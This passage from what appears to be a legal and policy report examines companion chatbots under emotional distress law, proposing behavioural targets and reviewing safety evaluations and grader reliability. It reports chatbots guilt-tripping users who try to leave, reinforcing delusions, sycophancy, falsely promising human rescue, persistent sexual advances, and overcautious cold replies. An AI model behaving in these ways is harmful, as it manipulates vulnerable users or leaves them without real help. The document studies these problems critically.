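| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 0.93 | 42 | 31 |

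The hint kept people in the conversation longest, yet they thought it no more deserving of a lawsuit than a neutral goodbye. Curiosity explained much of its effect. Anger, but not enjoyment, helped explain why people answered the manipulative replies in general. In a sample of participants who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

The ratings are a rough guide to how jurors might react. They should reassure developers about isolated messages, since even the pretend grab scored well below the midpoint. But people were judging one message to an imagined adult, and a jury might react very differently to hundreds of messages sent to a lonely 13-year-old.

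The app tests do not show why the chatbots behaved this way. The cause could be a reward for time spent, a clingy persona or romantic fiction in the training data. A claimant would want records of the company's own experiments. If staff tested several goodbyes and kept the one that lengthened sessions most, they chose the behaviour, and the company can no longer call it an accident of training.

### Emotional support that starts with an ordinary task

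These problems can also arise with general assistants. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people often come to rely on an assistant by accident. Someone who asks for help with a tense email may mention being upset, get a kind reply, and next time go to the chatbot with the problem itself. Adam Raine first used a chatbot for homework, and Alice Carrier first used one for computer problems.

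The main evidence is a study, run in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to GPT-4o for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those who discussed personal matters, preference for confiding in a human fell by 10.3% and preference for confiding in an AI rose by 11.6%. Among those free to choose their topics, the first fell by 5.4% and the second rose by 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among those who discussed impersonal topics.

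The comparison between topics makes it more likely that the personal conversations caused the shift. But participants reported what they would prefer rather than what they did, and preferring a chatbot is not an injury. The study is therefore much better evidence that dependence is foreseeable than that it harmed any claimant. Given this result, the developer of a general assistant will struggle to argue that it never expected users to rely on the assistant emotionally.

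Shi and colleagues suggest telling users when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support, encouraging them to talk to other people, and limiting how much the chatbot remembers from emotional conversations. Each measure has drawbacks. For example, frequent notices are irritating, and someone who has just disclosed something painful may take one as a rejection.

### Withdrawing a companion and other hypotheses

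Developers often change and retire their models. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reported something like grief, according to earlier research that De Freitas and colleagues cite. The users' reaction is evidence of real attachment, but it does not make the change wrongful, and developers sometimes have to remove a dangerous feature quickly.

An emotional distress claim over the withdrawal of a companion chatbot would be weak in most cases, because a company that ends a service for business or safety reasons is not behaving outrageously. A claimant might do better if the company had sold the companion as permanent, knew that a particular user was in crisis and removed it overnight. Character.AI gave its younger users nearly four weeks' notice that it would end open-ended chats, a sensible precaution when the danger isn't immediate.

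Knox and colleagues closely examine four "harmful traits" of companion chatbots: vulnerability to being shut down, the lack of a natural end to the relationship, anxious attachment on the companion's part, and a tendency to make users feel protective of it. They discuss fourteen more in less detail. They offer their causal links, from design to trait and from trait to harm, as hypotheses for others to test, though they give some examples, such as Replika users who felt guilty about abandoning their companions.

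A claimant's expert therefore should not present these traits as proven causes of injury. The traits are more useful to designers, partly because Knox and colleagues define harm by asking whether the person would have been better off with a more responsibly designed companion, or with none. A court considering a safer alternative design asks a similar question. One example from Knox and colleagues is a kind of Tamagotchi, the 1990s virtual pet, that found a partner and moved away instead of dying. A companion could end its story similarly.

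### What safer designs could cost users

Companion chatbots also help people, and they are available at any hour. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that talking to one can reduce loneliness, mainly because users feel heard. Namvarpour and colleagues cite studies in which companion chatbots reduced stress and anxiety. Shi and colleagues review research showing that people often rate AI replies as more supportive than human ones.

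These benefits matter in court because one of California's tests for a defective design, which the Raines invoke, is whether the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. A developer can fairly argue that a colder chatbot would be worse for many lonely people. This argument is strongest for warmth and memory, which help people feel heard. It is much weaker for guilt-inducing goodbyes, which kept people talking without making them enjoy it.

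Most of the evidence of benefit concerns how people feel in the short term. In one study, a companion chatbot reduced loneliness among people who used it for 15 minutes a day for a week. A person could feel less lonely that week but have fewer people to call after months of use. Developers who want to rely on these benefits should measure them over the periods in which the alleged harms develop.

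The table below rates how well the evidence connects each choice to harmful conduct or distress. None of this evidence proves causation in an individual case.

| Choice | Legal test it bears on most | Strength of the evidence | Safer alternative | Cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding approval or time spent | Negligence; recklessness if staff saw the harm and carried on | Good for the mechanism, but the evidence of selective manipulation comes from simulated users and 2024 models | Use trained raters and users' later wellbeing, and check results for dependent users separately | Slower, more expensive training and probably less use |
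| Claims to be human | Outrageousness, especially with children or delusional users | Moderate: the company's own help page and allegations | Step out of character for sincere questions | Spoils some fiction |
| "Therapist" characters | Undertaking | Moderate for their existence, weak for the harm they cause | Block professional titles outside clear fiction | Loses some harmless characters and some support that users value |
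| Romantic role-play with minors | Outrageousness and recklessness | Detailed allegations, but no court findings | Block it for anyone who may be a minor | Wrongly restricts some adults |
| Missing age checks | Negligence; recklessness if the company knew it had many child users | Strong that self-declared ages are easy to evade, weaker on causation | Estimate age from behaviour and verify doubtful cases | Less privacy and more errors |
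| Memory of vulnerabilities | Outrageousness, through known susceptibility; special relationship | Weak: plausible mechanism, unconvincing example in Carrier | Use sensitive notes for safety only, and let users see and delete them | A less personal companion |
| Sexual advances after a refusal | Outrageousness, through persistence | Moderate: 800 unverified reviews, none later than 2023 | Enforce refusals with a fixed setting and a filter | Less flexible role-play |
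| Messages that discourage leaving | Outrageousness if persistent; recklessness if staff chose them to lengthen sessions | Strong that they prolong conversations, weak that they cause severe distress | Accept the first goodbye | Shorter sessions and less revenue |
| Weak crisis responses in long conversations | Negligence; recklessness after warnings; undertaking if the chatbot promises help | Moderate: lower scores in longer tests and detailed allegations | Track risk across the whole conversation and send serious cases to trained staff | Staff costs, false alarms and less privacy |
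| Abrupt withdrawal of a companion | Special relationship | Weak for legal harm, though users report grief | Give notice and a planned ending, except in emergencies | Keeps an old model running for longer |

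## Turning the legal standards into behavioural targets

A developer that wants its companion to accept a user's first goodbye has to define what that means for the people and programs that grade replies. The legal tests give little help because courts apply them after the conduct, when they have the facts and a jury can settle doubtful cases. A developer needs instructions that graders can apply to thousands of replies before anyone is harmed.

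### Why "do not be outrageous" cannot be trained or tested

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, fixes in advance what counts as compliance, while a standard leaves that to judgement. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) gives the example of a spill in a grocery store: the law requires the store to take reasonable care in cleaning it up but does not set a time limit, such as three minutes. The outrageousness requirement is an especially vague standard, and the judges in *Zeltwanger* disagreed about how it applied to the same facts.

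The vagueness of "outrageous" causes trouble in training. If raters split evenly over which of two replies is more outrageous, the reward model scores both the same and the chatbot learns nothing from the comparison. If nearly all raters agree, the signal is strong, but developers don't need a legal term to know that a chatbot shouldn't tell a suicidal man that nobody would miss him. The term therefore helps least in the close cases where developers most need guidance.

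Testing is no easier, because a grader who sees one reply cannot tell whether the companion has been writing the same thing for six weeks or whether the user has asked it to stop. A companion could also get a perfect score and still be unkind in ways no developer should aim for, because courts tolerate a great deal of unkindness.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar point about honesty, which it calls a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". The article offers a useful test of whether guidance is specific enough. One reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write a reply that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the guidance.

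Rules are easier to test than standards, but they can forbid good behaviour. "Never mention a user's illness", for example, would stop a companion from asking how the user's chemotherapy went. A workable behavioural target needs a main requirement that is nearly as specific as a rule, exceptions for cases where it gives a bad result, and examples close to the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

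### From a legal factor to a target

The six-step procedure below uses the example of Replika users who complained that the companion kept making sexual advances after they had refused.

1. Identify the legal factor. Persisting after someone objects makes conduct more outrageous.
2. Name the observable behaviour. The companion makes a sexual or romantic advance. "Harasses the user" is too vague, because each grader would have to decide what it means.
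3. State the triggering context. The user has declined an earlier advance or chosen a non-romantic setting.
4. Set the required response. The companion makes no further advances and doesn't complain about the refusal.
5. List the exceptions and who can invoke them. An adult can change the setting, but the chatbot cannot infer the change from a friendly message.
6. Assign the target to the model, the product or both. The product stores the refusal and blocks further advances, and the model acknowledges the refusal and moves on.

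Exceptions need limits, or a user could talk the chatbot out of any target. The Model Spec dated October 27, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) sets these limits by giving each instruction a level of authority. Neither users nor outside developers can override instructions at the top two levels. They can override the rest, some only by explicit instruction and others through context alone. For example, a user who asks the chatbot to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

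Developers can easily neglect the last step. OpenAI points out that its Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product, which also includes memory and monitoring. Training the model to respect a refusal isn't enough if the refusal has to last for months, because the product also has to store it.

### Exploiting a disclosed vulnerability

Courts treat cruelty as worse when the defendant knows that the claimant is susceptible. A first attempt at a target might be:

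> The chatbot must not mention a user's illness, bereavement or insecurity unless the user raises it in the same conversation.

Suppose a woman told her companion in March that her husband had died, and in December she writes that she is dreading Christmas. Under this rule the chatbot has to reply as though it had never heard of him. The rule also misses some of the worst behaviour. A companion could tell a man who fears abandonment that everybody else will leave him in the end, without once mentioning the fear. A second version covers both cases:

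The chatbot must not use a disclosed vulnerability in a message that belittles the user, urges them to withdraw from other people, or presses them to stay or to pay. It may refer to the vulnerability in order to comfort, inform or protect them.

Graders can apply most of these standards to the words of the reply without having to decide what the chatbot intended, which they couldn't do reliably.

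A user who wants harsh criticism exposes the next gap. A novelist who has had an eating disorder asks for a brutal review of her manuscript, and the second version allows it. Then she writes, "Now roast me." OpenAI says its models should generally put a request like that ahead of their lower-level policy against abuse. But her three words don't reveal whether she wants jokes about her body, and a wrong guess could do real damage. So the third version adds:

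> If a user asks for harsh criticism or dark humour, the chatbot may criticise or joke about a vulnerability the user has disclosed only if the user names it in the request. The request never permits the chatbot to encourage self-harm or disordered eating, and it stops applying when the user asks the chatbot to stop or appears distressed.

If a man with cancer asks for jokes about his own funeral, the chatbot can make them. A user whose brother died last week and who makes one bitter remark about it is a harder case, because he has raised the subject but may not be asking for jokes. The chatbot should respond to his grief and not make jokes itself. Deciding whether a user "appears distressed" also still requires some judgement, though on a much narrower question than whether conduct is outrageous.

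The product has to help the model keep track of what a user has disclosed. OpenAI explains that the software cuts a ChatGPT conversation when it is too long for the model to process, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. A companion that has lost the disclosure cannot deliberately avoid the subject and may raise it by accident.

### Promising help that will not come

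The Enneking family's allegation that ChatGPT falsely promised human intervention suggests a simple rule, based on the law of undertakings:

> The chatbot must never say that anyone will read the conversation or send help.

This would have prevented the alleged promise. But some products do have human reviewers or parental alerts, and a teenager who asks whether her parents might find out would get a false answer. The second version depends on the facts:

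> The chatbot may describe only the safety features that the developer lists as working for this user, including their limits. If the user seems to expect a rescue, and the chatbot cannot arrange one, it tells them that it can't, gives a crisis contact and encourages them to reach someone nearby.

Fiction breaks this version. A user is writing a thriller in which an emergency dispatcher tells a trapped character that an ambulance is coming, and the chatbot interrupts to explain that it has no ambulances. The third version adds:

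> Characters in a story may promise help to other characters. If the user appears to be in real danger, or sincerely asks whether help is coming, the chatbot leaves the story and answers truthfully.

Anthropic uses a similar test for when a chatbot must not deny being an AI. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes Anthropic's instruction never to do so "to a user who sincerely wants to know". A chatbot will sometimes misjudge sincerity, and it makes sense to accept many role-play scenes spoiled by taking a user too seriously in order to avoid leaving one sincere user waiting for help that isn't coming.

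Ordinary reassurance is usually harmless. The legal idea of reliance helps identify the exceptions, which are statements that would lead a person who believed them to do less to get help. "Stay where you are, they're on their way" would have that effect, while "I'm here to talk" usually would not.

This target is the easiest of the three to check, because the only question is whether the feature exists. It also depends on the developer keeping the list accurate. If reviewers are two days behind, the entry for human review has to include that delay.

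### Discouraging a user from leaving or seeking other people

Persistence and dependence are the relevant legal factors here. The first version tries to remove every hook:

> When the user says goodbye, the chatbot replies with a short goodbye and no question. It never criticises anyone in the user's life.

A man who has spent the evening describing how hopeless he feels writes, "Goodbye, and thanks for everything." A cheerful farewell might be the worst possible reply. The second sentence fails too, because a woman whose boyfriend hits her needs to hear that she is in danger. The second version handles both:

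The chatbot accepts an ordinary goodbye the first time, without guilt-tripping the user, dropping teasing hints or making demands. If the user seems to be in danger, it asks directly about their safety and points them to help. It may describe someone's behaviour as harmful, but it must not present itself as a substitute for other people or discourage the user from confiding in them.

Then a user asks a character to beg her lover not to board a train. That is ordinary romantic fiction, and the chatbot should write it. Ten minutes later she types, "I have to go now," which could be dialogue or could mean that she's going to bed. The third version settles the doubt in favour of letting her go:

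> Characters in a story may plead with one another. If it is unclear whether the user is leaving the scene or the app, the chatbot treats the user as leaving the app.

Emotional distress law would not have led a developer to ban teasing hints, since De Freitas and colleagues' participants saw no more cause to sue over them than over a neutral goodbye. The reason to ban them is that they work against the user's decision to leave.

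The table divides the work and shows who can relax each target.

| Target | Model's part | Product's part | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed vulnerability | Follow the limits on how replies use it | Carry serious disclosures into later conversations, and let users see and delete them | An adult user, one subject at a time; nobody for encouragement of self-harm |
| Promises of help | Describe only listed features | Update the list when a feature changes or fails | Nobody, except within a story |
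| Leaving and other people | Accept the first goodbye and check for danger | Send no notifications coaxing the user back | An adult user, within a story |

Targets for children need narrower exceptions, particularly for romance and harsh jokes. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, which is a precedent for adding targets for minors instead of writing one target for everybody.

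### Legal limits that do not translate

The proximity rules determine who may sue and give little guidance on how a chatbot should behave. The parents in *Ko* could sue because they watched the abuse live, but a message that is dangerous for a child is just as dangerous if nobody else is watching. Turning the rule into a target would lead to absurd designs, such as a companion that is kinder when a parent is watching. Florida's impact rule and the Texas gap-filling rule are equally useless as behavioural targets.

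The recklessness standard translates mostly into instructions for staff. A developer can specify who reads a complaint, how soon, and who has the authority to withdraw a model. Rules for the chatbot itself cannot replace these instructions. The chatbot cannot measure whether its conduct results in severe distress, but signs of distress in a conversation are a useful trigger for action.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution

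The current Model Spec is dated October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

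Honesty in this version includes being truthful about what the model does, which is close to the target on promises of help. A new subsection covers how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. That would help the companion remember the widow's husband, and the target on vulnerability adds a limit on what the companion may do with that memory.

OpenAI had already covered part of the third target. In October 2025 it changed the Spec to say that the model should support users' real-world relationships, according to *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an emotional reliance test from the same month that checks replies against the company's policies on unhealthy dependence. The Spec also commits OpenAI to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for "non-beneficial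 time-on-site". This commitment is welcome, but the word "non-beneficial" weakens it, since a company can usually find some benefit in a long conversation.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), dated January 21, 2026, describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its model Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was moving away from a simple list of rules. A model with good judgement could handle the widow and the dispatcher even if nobody had anticipated their situations. But two graders may disagree over whether a bad reply broke the constitution. Fixed points, such as the instruction about denying being an AI, reduce that problem but don't remove it.

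*Claude's AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, recommends that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law. This would make the terms depend less on one company's views. But human rights treaties consist largely of broad standards, so graders would still need something more specific.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the October 2026 Spec much like its predecessor and complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers. Neither the model nor the reader can learn what to do in a difficult case from an example that everybody would get right. The same criticism applies to any set of behavioural targets whose examples include only villains and victims. The cases of the widow, the novelist and the woman with the violent boyfriend are more useful because in each one a sensible-looking rule fails.

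### Research on law as an alignment target

Using law to shape an AI system's behaviour has become a small research field. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and describes three approaches. Developers can train a system to obey the laws that would apply to a person in its place, borrow judges' methods for interpreting unclear rules, or copy legal structures, such as an agent's duty to stay within its authority.

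The first approach works poorly for emotional distress law because "do not intentionally or recklessly inflict distress" depends on a state of mind, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that human concepts such as intent may not fit AI systems. The second approach is more promising. Kolt and colleagues report that researchers are already building collections of past decisions to guide AI systems, and cases such as *Alcorn* and *Slocum* show which facts change the result. But those cases concern employers and shop staff, so someone still has to decide how far they apply to a companion chatbot.

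The fiduciary duty of loyalty, discussed under the third approach, would require a system to act strictly in its user's best interests. It would rule out making users feel guilty for saying goodbye far more directly than IIED does. However, courts have not imposed such a duty on chatbot developers, and a companion that decides what is best for an adult could become overbearing.

Kolt and colleagues argue that democratic law has a legitimacy that company policies lack, and they describe legal alignment as a lower bound, not a complete solution. The legitimacy argument works well for a precise statute. It is weaker here because a court's standard leaves most of the choices to the developer, such as whether one teasing hint is too many, and nobody voted on those choices. A developer should therefore publish its targets and the reasons for them, and not present them as simply what the law requires.

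### Can models predict what people find outrageous?

Developers often use language models as graders, so it matters whether models judge conduct as ordinary people do. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published experiments on lay judgement, with language models in place of people. In the experiment on negligence, the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger had asked people to judge someone who skipped a precaution, varying how many others took it and how much it cost.

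| Change in the scenario | Effect on people's ratings (21-point scale) | Effect on models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people take the precaution, not 10% | 4.98 points more negligent | 9.71 points more negligent |
| The precaution is cheap enough to be worth taking | 1.1 points more negligent, which could be chance | 4.41 points more negligent |

Like people, the models gave common practice more weight than cost, but the effect of common practice was about twice as large in the models as in people, and the effect of cost was about four times as large. Textbooks generally give cost more weight, so the models weren't just repeating legal doctrine. Arbel also ran every scenario in a fresh session, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

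Patel and colleagues compared 26 models from 2024 and 2025 with 500 people on 25 questions about reasonable amounts. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied much less. Nearly all the models answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, which treats a standard as if it were a rule. Their answers also favoured companies. The median model answer for the share of profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features was 5%, while the median human answer was 15%. A developer that uses a model to grade its own product should account for this bias.

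Neither study tested outrageousness. The study by Patel and colleagues came closest, with a question about how many inappropriate comments a coworker should make before someone reports them. The models' answers did not differ significantly from people's, which is mildly encouraging, but the question was about the number of comments at work, not how bad they were.

There are two good reasons to doubt that the ability carries over. First, outrageousness is a threshold, so a grader that exaggerates effects will put some conduct on the wrong side of it even if it ranks every case correctly. Second, a judge sends the question to a jury when reasonable people could differ, so a developer needs to know how widely opinions vary, and these models understated that variation. A model may still help a developer find which facts make a reply look worse, for example by comparing two exchanges that are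 identical except that the user discloses an illness in one. The developer should not use it to certify a reply as legally safe until someone has compared its judgements of outrageousness with those of ordinary people.

### The objection that targets make chatbots cold

A developer that writes targets with lawsuits in mind may produce a companion that answers every sad message with a hotline number. Developers have an incentive to write targets this way, and the October 2025 Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Training can also make a model cautious in situations where nobody intended it to be. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside OpenAI, says that model behaviour reflects both explicit design decisions and the unintended ways in which they generalise. A chatbot trained to be careful about suicide may, for example,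 also respond stiffly to a user whose cat has died.

Much of this depends on what graders penalise. In an invented example, a warm reply to a grieving user has a 1% chance of being harmful, and graders deduct 100 points for harm, so the reply loses 1 point on average. If graders ignore coldness, replying with just a hotline number loses no points, so training will favour it. If they deduct 2 points for a cold reply, training will favour the warm one unless its risk of harm exceeds 2%. The chatbot then reserves its caution for conversations that need it. The law does not set these numbers, and choosing them means judging how much risk to accept for the sake of comfort.

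The targets should therefore include cases in which a cold reply fails. If a companion ignores what the widow says about her husband, graders should mark it down for violating the spirit of the first target. A warm reply also doesn't have to flatter the user. OpenAI wants its models to be polite, but not to tell white lies that amount to sycophancy and work against the user's interests.

IIED gives developers little reason to make chatbots cold, since courts leave so much room for blunt advice, dark jokes and harsh criticism of a user's poetry. The pressure to do so comes mainly from negligence and product claims, where a jury looks back at one terrible conversation and asks why the chatbot didn't do more. Any set of targets will leave some coldness. A tired user who signs off with an odd phrase will sometimes be irritated by a question about her safety, and developers should accept that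 irritation where the signs of danger are strong.

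## Testing a chatbot against the targets

A companion chatbot may accept a goodbye politely in the developer's own example and still plead with a woman who has talked to it every night for a month not to leave. To check for this, the developer has to run and grade many long conversations. Nobody can read them all, so language models usually do most of the grading.

### How to run a test

Suppose the target is that the chatbot accepts an ordinary goodbye but checks on a user who seems to be in danger. The developer could test it in five steps:

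1. Write scenarios with clinicians. Each one describes a person, what they reveal and when, and what a good reply would do. Every dangerous scenario needs a harmless twin. The hopeless man who writes "Goodbye, and thanks for everything" could be paired with one who writes it after getting help with a lasagne.
2. Simulate the user. Another language model plays the man for 20 turns or more.
3. Grade the conversations. A third model, known as the judge, answers narrow questions, such as whether the chatbot asked the man about his safety.
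4. Check the judge. Clinicians or lay people grade a sample of the same conversations without seeing its answers.
5. Keep testing after release, when real users will behave in ways the scenarios did not cover.

Simulated users are hard to design well. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Its early simulated users wrote several grammatically perfect paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. When the team later let them end the conversation, many did so in apparent frustration. A fixed script avoids these problems and gives every chatbot the same messages, but a scripted user can't answer the chatbot's questions.

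### Why single-message tests miss gradual distress

Many tests send the chatbot one message that describes an obvious crisis, but people often reveal less than that, even to professionals. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 35 visits to British family doctors in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss.

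A woman planning dinner with a chatbot might mention that she isn't hungry and, ten messages later, that she hasn't slept. Neither remark is alarming, and each comes with a request that the chatbot can answer without mentioning the remark. A single-message test only measures whether the model recognises the pattern after someone else has put the two remarks together.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. The models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on longer conversations. But the two groups of conversations also differed in other ways, so gradual disclosure may not explain the gap. Peart and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate its effect.

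### The same five remarks, together or apart

The Oxford researchers worked with three community mental health support workers in London to script a conversation in which a young person asks for help with everyday tasks: replying to a friend named Sarah, captioning holiday photos, cooking pasta, working out a budget and planning a weekend away.

The team then wrote five remarks for each of nine scenarios, suggesting depression, psychosis or domestic abuse at one of three levels of seriousness. One mild remark suggesting depression was "sorry slow, not sleeping well". In one version of each conversation, the user made all five remarks in message 21. In another, the user made one remark in each of messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. A control version had none of these remarks.

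The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models in June and July 2026. They graded the reply to message 21 on a five-step scale: no acknowledgement, empathy only, a gentle suggestion to seek support, a firm instruction to seek it, and dealing with the user's safety before the task. Two of the support workers independently chose the reply they expected in each scenario. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the lower expectation in the other three.

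| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | At least gently suggested support, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 usually offered some support despite its 3% result, but the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. Grok 4.3 failed to acknowledge users' distress in 57% of the conversations where the remarks were spread out, compared with 1% when they came together.

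The researchers had edited the combined remarks to read naturally, which might have made them clearer. When they repeated the experiment with the remarks combined word for word, all six models still did worse with the spread-out remarks, though the difference was somewhat smaller for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

The grading may have been biased, because Peart and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and the two Claude models scored highest. The first author graded 80 replies without knowing which version they came from and agreed closely with the judge. This makes serious bias unlikely, although she was not one of the support workers. Grading only one reply also means that a model could fail if it urged the user to see a doctor at message 11 but did not repeat the advice.

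The results also come from one English script in one young person's voice. The researchers tested the models through the API, the connection software developers use, with no system prompt and with reasoning switched off. A finished product with memory and safety filters might do better or worse. Even so, a developer that tests only single messages now has good reason to think its testing is incomplete.

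### Results for companions, teenagers and delusions

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested finished products through their public interfaces. A language model played six people in suicidal crisis in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A judge counted harmful behaviours, such as endorsing a user's hopeless beliefs or replacing professional care.

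Harmful behaviour occurred at least five times in 92.5% of conversations with a Character.AI "therapist" and 76.7% of those with Replika. The figure was 82.5% for Grok 4.3, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.5 did better when users described explicit suicide plans than when they expressed suicidal thoughts without a plan. Together with the Oxford results, this suggests that GPT-5.5's safeguards work best when the danger is explicit.

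A chatbot can recognise a crisis and still respond badly. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations and still behaved harmfully in most of them. In *DistressBench*, models missed at least one required action in 35.3% of the cases where they had fully recognised a crisis. Developers should therefore grade both whether a chatbot recognises a crisis and how it then responds.

The companion results are alarming, but they depend on a judge's grades, and the six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour rather than those grades. Liao and colleagues also wrote the simulated users to reflect Singapore and its mix of languages, which may have affected some products more than others.

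In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer and older models on 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. They paused each conversation at a chosen point, copied it and continued each copy differently. For example, the teenager might accept help in one copy and turn it down in another.

The overall failure rate was 43.3% without a system prompt telling the model that the user was a teenager and how to respond, and 24.9% with one. GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest rate without the prompt, at 14%. A model failed a criterion if it failed in any copy of the scenario, so these rates are not the chances that a single conversation goes badly. The prompt reduced failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Without the prompt, failures on diagnosis, medication and drug use rose by roughly 10 to 12 percentage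 points when teenagers challenged a refusal.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to delusions, using real chat histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers gave each model a history up to one of the user's messages and graded its next reply. On delusion and sycophancy, every model did better than the chatbots in the original conversations, but none was free of harmful behaviour, and newer or larger models were not always better. GPT-5.4 reinforced delusions more often when it saw more of the earlier conversation. Moore and colleagues had funding from OpenAI and Google programmes, and Allan Brooks helped them find participants, so people on both sides of the litigation contributed to the research.

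There is less evidence on whether companions encourage dependence in ordinary conversation. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested models with 368 prompts and found that their replies encouraged companionship much more often than they kept boundaries. The models tested, such as Claude 4 and Gemma 3, are now old.

### Checking the graders

An AI judge that overlooks harm makes a dangerous chatbot look safe. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that an early judge matched clinicians' ratings only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the question. The judge never gave the worst rating, which clinicians gave 7% of the time.

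The team then broke the grading into narrow questions. In Bentley, Belli and colleagues' *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the main judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. But the judges tested caught only 77% to 85% of what clinicians rated highly harmful.

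When clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Expert witnesses could easily disagree in the same way over a chat log in court, so a developer should keep individual ratings as well as the average.

A high agreement figure can also be misleading. The judge in *SAFE-Teen* matched the clinicians' majority in 91% of cases, but most of those cases concerned whether a criterion applied. Agreement on the quality of replies was 0.66 on the same scale, below the 0.70 that Bentley and colleagues treat as reliable.

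Using several judges helps reduce random errors. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) describes a panel of three models that graded replies on INTIMA's measures, and all three disagreed only about 1.57% of the time. But models can agree and all be wrong, so people still need to check a panel's grades.

Clinicians can judge whether a reply was safe, but a developer needs lay people to check grades for outrageousness. The developer could show the same conversations to several hundred adults and record how much they disagree. Some of them should not know how a conversation ended, because people who know that the user died will probably judge the same replies more harshly.

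### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Failure rates of 13% or 43% are easy to detect. Encouraging suicide should be much rarer, and a test may not turn up a single case.

If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the bound is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the true rate could still be 0.1%. If a chatbot has 1.2 million sensitive conversations a week, an assumed figure in line with OpenAI's 2025 estimate of users at risk, there could be up to 1,200 failures a week.

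If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the 3,000 tests provide as much evidence as 2,400 tests with a judge that catches every failure. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises to 0.125%, or 1,500 failures a week.

Reducing the bound to 12 failures a week would take 300,000 test conversations with no failures, scored by a perfect judge. Belli and colleagues put the cost of their test at about $220 for at least 200 conversations, so 300,000 would cost up to about $330,000. A large developer could afford that, but the extra tests are much less useful if they repeat the same scenarios.

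Suppose the 3,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios run 30 times each. If the chatbot either always passes or always fails a given scenario, the 3,000 tests provide only as much information as 100. The bound is then about 3%, or 36,000 failures a week. In less extreme cases, statisticians divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With 30 runs and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 770 independent tests, and the bound is roughly 4,700 failures a week.

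Real conversations are connected in more ways, because the same person comes back, stored memory can carry a mistake forward, and one bad update reaches everyone at once. The same 1,200 failures could be one each for 1,200 people or 100 each for 12 people. The average failure rate would be the same in both cases, but the second looks much more like the persistent abuse that courts have found outrageous.

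### False alarms and unwanted help

A chatbot can do well on many safety tests by being overcautious. In the Oxford study, a reply passed if it was at least as strong as the support workers wanted, so a model that interrupted every task to discuss safety would have scored 100%. Peart and colleagues recommend adding conversations with harmless remarks, such as a mention of one late night, to catch overcautious models.

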